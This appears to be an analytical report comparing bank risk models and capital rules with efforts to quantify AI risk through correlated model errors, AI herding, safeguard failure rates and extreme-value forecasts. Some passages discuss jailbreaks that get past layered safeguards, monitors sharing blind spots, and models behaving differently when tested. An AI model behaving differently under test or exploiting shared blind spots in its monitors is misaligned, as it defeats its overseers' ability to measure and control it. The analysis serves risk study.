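The leverage ratio is a safeguard against errors in any risk model. Under the Basel rules, a bank's core capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, regardless of how risky they are judged to be. That is roughly 3 to 30 times the market-risk requirements, as a share of trading assets, that the FSA reported for four banks in 2007. UBS would have needed $1.5 billion of capital for its $50 billion of super-seniors, however safe it thought they were.

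However, the leverage ratio requires the same $30 million of capital for $1 billion of Treasury bonds as for $1 billion of risky loans. If this is a bank's tightest limit, the bank can raise its income by replacing Treasuries with risky loans. The ratio therefore works best as a backstop to rules that distinguish between assets. It also doesn't guarantee safety, since US commercial banks had been subject to a simpler version for decades before 2008.

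A rule that doesn't rely on a model can still become hard to enforce in a crisis. In April 2020 the Fed feared that the leverage ratio would stop the largest banks from lending and trading, so it excluded Treasury bonds and deposits at the central bank from the calculation for a year.

### March 2020

Nine of the largest US banks had 57 exceedances in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each, when accurate models would have produced about 0.6 each. The banks' average rate was one day in ten, the same as at the worst of the five banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied during the 2007–2008 crisis. However, exceedances were counted more strictly in 2020, because rules in force since 2013 require banks to leave out fees and interest and assume that the previous day's portfolio stayed unchanged.

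Abboud and colleagues tested whether better models would have had fewer exceedances. They ran several VaR models on a portfolio split equally among US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best GARCH versions had 6 exceedances in the quarter and historical simulation had 9. A GARCH model with week-old data and parameters from 2019 had 11. They concluded that extraordinary markets, not poor modelling, caused most of the exceedances.

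The comparison shows that the banks' models were about as good as the alternatives, but not that they were adequate, since every model understated the risk at the same time. Abboud and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the market itself changed. The estimated reaction to the latest shock in the GARCH model rose from 0.29 before the crash to 0.39 by the end of March, but the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.11, so the rise could be chance. They also say that market moves were often far larger than in 2008, but for public indices they compare the worst day of early 2020 with the 1% threshold for 2007–2009, which exaggerates the difference.

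Under the normal rules, the exceedances would have raised banks' capital multipliers and added $3.3 billion, or 9%, to their requirements. US regulators first froze the multipliers and then excluded every exceedance between 6 and 27 March. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let firms offset the higher multiplier. The regulators had a good reason, because demanding more capital from every bank during a crash could start the forced selling that Persaud described. But the relief also gives banks another reason to follow one another, because regulators may forgive exceedances that all banks share but will raise the capital requirement of a bank that has them alone.

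The capital held up well. The 9% figure implies total requirements of around $37 billion for the 32 banks under the rule, while the nine large banks lost $6.3 billion on exceedance days, calculated as if their portfolios had not changed. The banks among them that reported full trading results made money overall because customers traded heavily and new positions were profitable, whereas in 2008 trading had dried up. The Fed's emergency purchases also calmed markets within weeks, so March 2020 tested the banks with that support.

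### August 2024, April 2025 and 2026

On 5 August 2024 Japanese shares fell 12% and the sell-off spread abroad, but *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic* counts only nine exceedances at 34 banks in that quarter. *US dealers tally most VAR breaches since mid-2023* covers the end of 2024. In April 2025 new US tariffs set off a sell-off on a scale that the ECB said had not been seen since the start of the pandemic. *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* gives 34 exceedances for that quarter, compared with 207 in early 2020 for a wider group of banks than the Fed's nine. The expected figures below assume 62 trading days per quarter, 32 banks for the wider group in 2020 and 34 banks in later quarters.

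| Quarter | Banks | Exceedances | Expected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2020 | Nine large US banks | 57 | 6 |
| First of 2020 | All reporting US banks | 207 | 20 |
| Third of 2024 | 34 banks | 9 | 21 |
| Fourth of 2024 | US dealers | 15 | 21 |
| Second of 2025 | US banks | 34 | 21 |

The two counts for 2024 are below what accurate models would produce, although the press treated them and the others as signs of trouble. VaR is still too high in ordinary times and too low in turmoil, as it was before and during the 2007–2008 crisis.

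The count for August 2024 also doesn't show the size of one of the losses. Goldman lost $407 million in a day, 258% of its VaR. A bank should see a loss that size about once in four million years under a normal distribution, and about once in seven years with a tail index of 3. Goldman's previous loss on that scale, 266% of VaR, had come four and a half years earlier. The Basel Committee found that the episode had no significant impact on the global banking system, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Basel Committee approves annual G-SIB assessment* (2024).

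*BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceedances each in April 2025. JPMorgan also had two that quarter, and its multiplier rose to 3.5, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. That multiplier corresponds to six exceedances in 250 days, and an accurate model would have six or more in about one year in 25. The multiplier starts to rise at five exceedances, and an accurate model would have five or more in about one year in nine. More than 30 banks are under the rule, so three or four should be penalised by chance in a typical year even if all their models were accurate.

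The exceedances have continued in 2026. Goldman, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley all had some in the first quarter, and Goldman was the worst hit (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). In the third quarter the US total more than doubled, and Goldman and Bank of America received higher capital multipliers (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

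All these episodes involved fast moves in assets with live prices, and in 2020 and 2025 markets recovered much of the loss within months. They are a fair test of VaR and the capital behind it, but they provide little evidence about a repeat of UBS's losses, which built up over a year in securities that hardly anyone was trading.

### Where the trading-book rules stand in late 2026

The Basel Committee's members originally agreed to apply the new trading-book rules from January 2022. Canada and Japan now apply them, but the three largest Western jurisdictions have not finished implementing them.

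| | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US | Regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 with no start date; banks still use VaR and stressed VaR |
| EU | The rules are due to apply from January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 |
| UK | The standard formula is due in January 2027 and the rules for internal models in January 2028 |

The EU postponed its start twice to avoid holding European banks to stricter rules than their American competitors. Under the June 2026 act, a bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and member states had six months to veto the act. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI the Capital Requirements Regulation market risk transitional provision regulations 2026* (2026) reports that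 banks in the UK may keep their existing models through 2027.

Few banks seem likely to use the new expected-shortfall models. The EU's relief has done little to encourage them, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect only a small increase in use even if Europe copies American changes. Most trading desks would therefore use the regulators' standard formula, which applies the same risk weights and correlations at every bank. This stops banks from choosing flattering assumptions, but any error in the formula would affect every bank that uses it.

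Dealers are now asking the European Commission to add a correlation parameter to that formula so that it recognises diversification across asset classes (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). The Basel Committee made a similar concession in 1996. In the Fed's data for March 2020, each exceedance at the nine large banks was linked to an average of more than two of four broad business lines.

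## Which AI risks could produce correlated extremes

An error in a widely used AI model affects every company that builds on it, just as an error in the regulators' standard formula affects every bank that uses it. So far, tests of AI models have shown only some of the features that made bank losses extreme, and the rest are still assumptions.

### Systemic and structural AI risk

Systemic AI risk here means the risk that failures of AI systems spread or coincide across many users or institutions. For example, if 500 hospitals use the same triage software and it misclassifies the same kind of patient in all of them, the failure is systemic, whereas an error with one patient at one hospital is an ordinary failure.

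The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects that research on finance looks for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions rather than in the properties of individual institutions. The threshold could miss a small model built into critical infrastructure but would cover a huge model that few people depend on.

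Structural AI risk is the risk that AI changes incentives or institutions so that harm follows without any single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), arguing that the usual division into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. For example, AI that analyses sensor data well could make a country's nuclear forces easier to find. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if every AI system works as intended. Securitisation similarly gave mortgage lenders less reason to interview applicants, even if no lender made a mistake.

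### The monoculture argument and its critics

The argument about AI monoculture began with hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Suppose a recruiter wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants and an algorithm wrongly rejects 10%. If two firms use separate recruiters whose errors are independent, 4% of good applicants will get no offer from either firm. If both firms switch to the algorithm, each makes better decisions, but 10% of good applicants get no offer from either. Overall quality can fall in this way without a crisis or other shock, though Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that it does not always happen.

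In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to different products that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They hypothesized that such products tend to reject the same people.

Later theoretical work is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can combine many others. In the example above, a shared tool that accepted anyone either recruiter approved would also reject only 4% of good applicants. In the second paper's simulations, markets where firms shared a combination of algorithms did best, markets where firms used different algorithms came a close second, and markets where firms shared one ordinary algorithm did worst.

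Combining models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, which researchers can measure.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

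| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the study's regression predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on Helm but 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture adds 8.

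Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts. Two people who have never met may both forget the same minus sign. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions. The source of the agreement matters little to someone who uses one model to check another, since the second model misses the error either way.

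Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that hired using those ratings. If 20 firms each ranked the applicants for the same job at random and interviewed the top quarter, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%. The 20% includes some unsuitable applicants whom every firm should reject.

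The results changed when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Hired applicants got jobs higher on their own lists when all firms used the same model, because an applicant wanted by one firm also had offers from the others. The firms did worst when they shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each of several companies. Those latest models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but in this simulation accuracy helped the firms more than diversity did.

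### Why a second vendor may not help

Buying from two vendors protects a firm if one of them goes bankrupt or has an outage. It gives less protection against model errors, because vendors train similar models on much of the same public text and refine them in similar ways.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much-quoted average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but this is weaker evidence of this overlap than it appears. The models forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. If half the answers are yes, two forecasters who pick numbers at random between 40% and 60% will have an error correlation of about 0.99. All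 three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. Spiro found no sign that these errors had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide to independence than the vendor's name. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Texts that share patterns compress better together. Models whose text had less in common also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation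 of −0.22. Still, groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

Some models from different vendors seem to err independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. With 62 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.12 figure runs from about −0.13 to 0.36. This reverses the pattern on the leaderboards, where the better models were more alike, so a firm cannot assume either result holds for its own task.

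### When every model fails at once

Even correct pairwise correlations do not determine how often a large group will fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero, as it would be if the models were independent. The questions might fall into four equally common types. If all three models get one type wrong, and a different single model gets each of the other types wrong, all three fail together 25% of the time. If instead all three get one type right, and a different pair gets each of the other types wrong, they never all fail together.

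Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for larger groups and gives a simple model of the danger. If a fraction π of questions defeats every model, and each model otherwise errs independently with probability a, then m models all fail on a fraction

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

With π at 5% and a at 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Each model is wrong 24% of the time, so anyone who assumed the ten were independent would expect them all to fail together on one question in 1.6 million. Adding models cannot reduce the joint failure rate below π.

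Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions from the benchmark MATH-500. All 67 got the same 17 questions wrong, or 5.2% of the total. The one-factor Gaussian copula, which rating agencies used for loan defaults, predicted 2.1% when Chen fitted it to the average correlation between models. A version fitted to each pair separately predicted 2.3%. This underestimate closely parallels 2008, but the remedy that Donnelly and Embrechts suggested for CDOs, a copula with tail dependence, did not work here. The Clayton copula, which has this property, predicted only 2.6%.

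These results rest on few events, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors are a bigger worry, because they can make every model look wrong at once. The automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers, since the best model scored only 83.6%, whereas DeepSeek had reported 97.3% on MATH-500 for its R1 model in January 2025. A second test, of programming, is less exposed to grading errors because it graded programs by running them. In that test, there were 5 problems out of 63 that all 18 models failed.

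Question format also affects how often models fail together. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer, since one of dozens of models is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Multiple-choice leaderboards like those Kim and colleagues used can therefore miss joint failures that would appear in open-ended work.

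### AI and financial stability

AI risk and the bank failures of 2008 overlap directly in finance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, extend the endogenous-risk argument to trading by AI. In their game-theoretic model, AI systems learn from common data, react very fast, and gain by selling early if they expect others to sell, which makes crises faster and more severe. AI can also steady a market, and it probably lowers volatility on ordinary days while making extreme losses more likely. If so, a bank's VaR would fall as its risk of extreme losses rose.

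Regulators treat this as a danger they should prepare for but have not observed. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that it was testing for AI "herding" that could amplify sell-offs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents cause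 herding.

The evidence so far is mixed, and much of it comes from simulations:

- Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, put language models through a trading experiment designed for people. The models herded less than human professionals had.
- Kazinnik (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Investors that learned by trial and error withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, while language models held varied beliefs and coordinated less.
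- Sabkha and Jbir used market data and found that AI adoption did not increase herding on average but amplified it in downturns.

The last result comes closest to direct evidence for the worry about extremes. But AI adoption grew alongside many other changes in markets, so AI's effect is hard to isolate.

A simulation by two Federal Reserve economists shows how much assuming independence can matter. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated 500,000 sessions of an AI agent that serves customers and can move money. They split the expected loss into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. An attacker strikes in 3% of sessions and worsens all three at once. The chance of a harmful action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage drops from 85% to 25%, and the reach grows 2.5-fold.

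Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average in the simulation is $1,775. Treating the factors as independent therefore roughly halves the estimate. It distorts the tail even more, since attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. UBS made a similar mistake when it ignored that its insurers were most likely to fail when it needed them.

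Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of 256 agents. The buffer needed against recoverable losses was $153 per agent if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model. They chose the simulation's parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from real agents, so the results show how a common cause can change the required buffer, but not how strong that cause is in practice.

### Shared faults, shared fixes and chance clusters

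Software has already caused a large joint failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many organisations had installed the same product and received the update together, which was enough to cause the failure without AI.

The same arrangement speeds up repairs, because when a supplier fixes a flaw in a shared AI model, every user of the hosted version gets the fix at once. Firms that run their own software have to install each patch themselves, and Breeden warned that attackers can work out from a published patch what flaw it repairs. A firm that is slow to install a patch may therefore be in more danger than before its release. Releasing an update to a small share of users first keeps much of the speed and limits the damage if the update is faulty.

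Several failures close together are not enough to show a common cause. If five large organisations have serious computer outages in the same week, chance alone could explain it, depending on how common such outages are. If they occur independently at an average of one a week, the probability that some seven-day stretch in a year contains at least five is about 47%. At one every two weeks, it is about 4%. Without a reliable count of ordinary outages, we can infer almost nothing about correlation from the cluster. Khandani and Lo had more evidence of a common cause for the losses of August 2007, because the strategies that lost money together were similar and the prices of their holdings rebounded together.

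Outages can also be correlated indirectly. Breeden said that AI is uncovering many flaws that firms need to patch quickly, and warned that patching can itself cause disruption. If many organisations patch in a hurry, outages become more frequent among them even without a shared fault, much as higher volatility raises every bank's losses.

### Which features are present

Correlated extremes don't require fat tails. If 1,000 firms depend on one AI model with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail at once, as with the loans that either all default or are all repaid. That probability is concentrated on one outcome rather than spread along a power-law tail, so no tail index would describe it.

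The best evidence for fat tails in the strict sense comes from cybercrime. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach, which would mean that the average is infinite. Those breaches predate modern AI, and nobody has a comparable record of losses from AI failures.

Regime change is easier to demonstrate. Breeden cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. The five US banks in the Federal Reserve study used about three years of market data on average. At the faster rate, task length would grow 512-fold in three years, so a three-year record of AI incidents would mostly describe much weaker systems.

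| Risk | Fat tails | Joint failure | Regime change | Monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors in AI decisions | Assumed | Shown in tests | Plausible | Shown in tests |
| Outages and cyberattacks | Shown for data breaches | Shown for software | Shown for attackers' tools | Shown for software, plausible for AI |
| AI-driven trading | Shown for prices, not for AI's effect on them | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
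| Structural risks | Assumed | Plausible | Part of the definition | Not required |

"Shown in tests" means only that tests have found a weakness the models share. How much harm it would cause depends on how people use the models. A wrong answer on a benchmark harms nobody, and firms can check an AI system's work or limit what it may do.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks had a profit or loss for every trading day, and even that was often too little data. In the earlier example, a risk manager needed about 525 daily results to become confident that an exceedance rate had risen from 1% to 3%. With one observation a month, the same test would take about 44 years. Most organisations that use AI have no comparable record. They may log errors, but they seldom know what each error cost, and they have little reason to publish that information. Unlike bankers, who had to wait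 for a bad trading day, researchers can put new questions to the same models whenever they like.

AI systems also face attackers, who, unlike falling house prices, adapt to find whatever does the most damage for the least effort. Nagaraj and Lee argue that sharing a model makes it a more attractive target, because the gain from breaking it grows with the number of users while the effort required may not. A low rate of past attacks is then poor evidence of safety, and two systems that have always failed separately may fail together once someone finds a flaw they share. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a backtest does not change how bonds behave.

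VaR also relied on prices to express every desk's risk in dollars. No agreed rate exists for converting leaked medical records, wrongful arrests and deaths into one another, and anyone who picks one hides a moral judgement in a constant. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank can hold capital against a trading loss because money makes up for lost money, but no reserve can make stolen data secret again, so only prevention works for harms of that kind.

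Structural risks fit the comparison worst because there may be no event to count. If AI gradually makes governments quicker to strike in a crisis, or leaves officials unable to check the decisions they sign, no single day counts as an exceedance. UBS's super-senior tranches also showed no sign of trouble for years, but they eventually had a market price, and when it fell, the bank had to recognise the loss. An institution that slowly loses the ability to correct its mistakes may never get such a signal.

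## What a defensible number for an AI risk would have to show

Researchers have begun to publish numbers for AI risks despite the shortage of loss records, and the EU expects developers of the most capable models to assess the risks from those models. The faults in banks' estimates before 2008 suggest five questions to ask about any number for an AI risk.

| Question | What went wrong at the banks |
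|---|---|
| What fixes the tail? | Historical simulation could not produce a loss worse than the worst day in its window |
| What does the estimate treat as independent? | UBS ignored that its insurers were more likely to fail if the CDOs they had insured lost value |
| Which period, or which generation of AI models, do the data come from? | A default model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 predicted that 6% of 2004 loans would default, and 13.9% did |
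| Who else relies on the same method? | The three main rating agencies all used the Gaussian copula |
| What does the estimate leave out? | UBS's super-senior tranches did not raise its VaR |

### How current methods arrive at a number

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Engineers split a possible accident into a chain of events, estimate the chance of each event given the ones before it, and multiply. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the idea to general-purpose AI. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools and access it has, and write out how each could lead to harm. A simplified chain looks like this:

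P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

With illustrative values of 90%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. Assessors record a band instead of an exact figure. The method has nine bands for likelihood, from more than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion, and six for severity. A table gives the risk level, from 0 to 9, for each pair of bands, and the assessors log the evidence and assumptions behind every choice.

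The non-profit SaferAI has tried to produce narrower and more exact estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the annual dollar damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each estimate is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For example, if 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected annual damage is $20 million. If AI lets each group make 75 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million.

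They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two public hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered in the roles of five invented experts. The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers were assumed to have AI as capable as the best models of October 2025.

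In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, apply extreme value theory to the answers of AI models. Their forecasts need no expert opinion. A model may refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, yet each request has some small chance, p, of getting a harmful answer each time it is sent. The researchers measure p for every request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend the line to much larger numbers of requests.

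Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of p has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in magnitude by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast p is therefore about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

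### Ten requests, or an expert's upper limit

Jones and colleagues' method estimates the tail from ten observations. They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

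The average error was much larger than that suggests, at a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. So the forecasts are themselves prone to extreme errors, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from one model, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. The forecasts don't yet have error bars, which Jones and colleagues list as future work.

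The tail in SaferAI's models comes from expert judgement. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to these answers, and for quantities such as damage the curve has an upper limit and assigns zero probability to anything larger. That is a strong assumption for cybercrime. If the damage per attack had a tail index as low as the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette estimated for data breaches, the upper limit would largely determine the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage is likely to be fat-tailed and recommend modelling the tail separately.

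In two of their results, for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated damage fell when attackers gained AI. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and less skewed ranges than in the no-AI estimates, and this alone lowers the average. If an attack costs $1 million in 98% of cases and $100 million in the other 2%, the average is $2.98 million. If the estimate with AI leaves out the 2%, the average falls to $1 million, and AI appears to have cut the damage by two-thirds.

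The published ranges also describe uncertainty about the average annual damage, not about the damage in a bad year. An average of $1 billion a year could mean $1 billion every year or $100 billion once a century.

### When safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against misuse: the model refuses dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers, and a monitor reviews suspicious accounts. If each misses one dangerous request in 100 and the misses are independent, all three miss the same request with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

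Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all of them, such as a request in a language that none of them handles well. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that all three miss is

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000, a thousand times the first estimate. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor.

| Safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
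|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

After the second safeguard, adding more of the same kind reduces the risk by almost nothing. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it tenfold. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor on the miss rate of systems that monitor AI agents. Adding monitors with the same blind spots cannot bring the miss rate below that floor.

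A developer could easily overlook the shared cause. In a test with 1,000 dangerous requests, each safeguard would miss about ten, and on average one request would get past all three. There is a 37% chance that none would, and the developer might then conclude that the safeguards are independent. The shared fraction also isn't constant, because an attacker looks for requests that get past all the safeguards.

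A miss rate of one request in 100 is also optimistic for some real safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra's miss rate of 8.5% is high partly because the requests were designed to get through. Three safeguards that each missed 8.5% of requests would all miss about one request in 1,600 if their misses were independent, and about one in 110 if a tenth of the misses shared a cause.

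SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full use of the AI. This leaves safeguards out, so the models avoid the error of treating safeguard failures as independent. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would work if someone measured the chance for all the safeguards together, but multiplying separate miss rates for each safeguard would reintroduce the error.

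The simulation handles another dependence well, because each run takes all its factors from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and the damage from each, and another expects no change. Half the runs then show a fourfold increase. If the simulation drew each factor from a random expert, only a quarter of the runs would show it, because half would mix the two experts' answers.

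Forecasts of rare model behaviour also assume independence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n requests is dangerous by treating the requests as independent draws. If one request in a million is dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous request in a million is 63%. Real requests may come in bursts, since someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it online. The average rate could be the same, with no dangerous requests on most days and thousands on a few. A developer who planned for the average would be unprepared for those few days, as banks were for exceedances that arrived almost all at once.

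### What a clean test record shows

A long run of tests without a failure is only limited evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

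If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is 1% after 300 tests and one in a million after 3 million. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of requests a day. At a billion a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures daily. The true rate could also be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit.

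The rule requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. If a tester rewords each of 100 ideas 30 times, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is then nearer 3% than 0.1%. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass any number of tests and still fail in real use.

Near misses contain information that the 3/n rule does not use. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly count as a pass in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues' method uses that request as a data point, so they can forecast failures that have not yet appeared in a test of the same size. But they assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and they have checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

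Much smaller probabilities need a different kind of support. Some aviation standards require the chance of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour, and nobody can fly three billion trouble-free hours before approving an aircraft. Engineers can instead combine the failure rates of parts they have tested separately. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems do not divide into such parts. An assessor who puts an AI scenario in the band below one in a trillion has an argument for doing so, but no count of past failures and no tested failure rates to combine. That is weaker support than Deutsche Bank had for its estimate of the loss it would exceed in one year out of 5,000.

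### A limit that expired with the next model

A record of no successful attacks applies only to the AI model that produced it. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

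If Sol also made 12 attempts, its failure in all of them puts its success rate below 22% with 95% confidence. (The 3/n rule, which is less exact for small n, gives 25%.) GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes put its rate above 76%. Both limits are correct, but anyone who had used Sol's limit to judge the danger from OpenAI's next generation would have badly underestimated it.

The change was also fast. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much weaker test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

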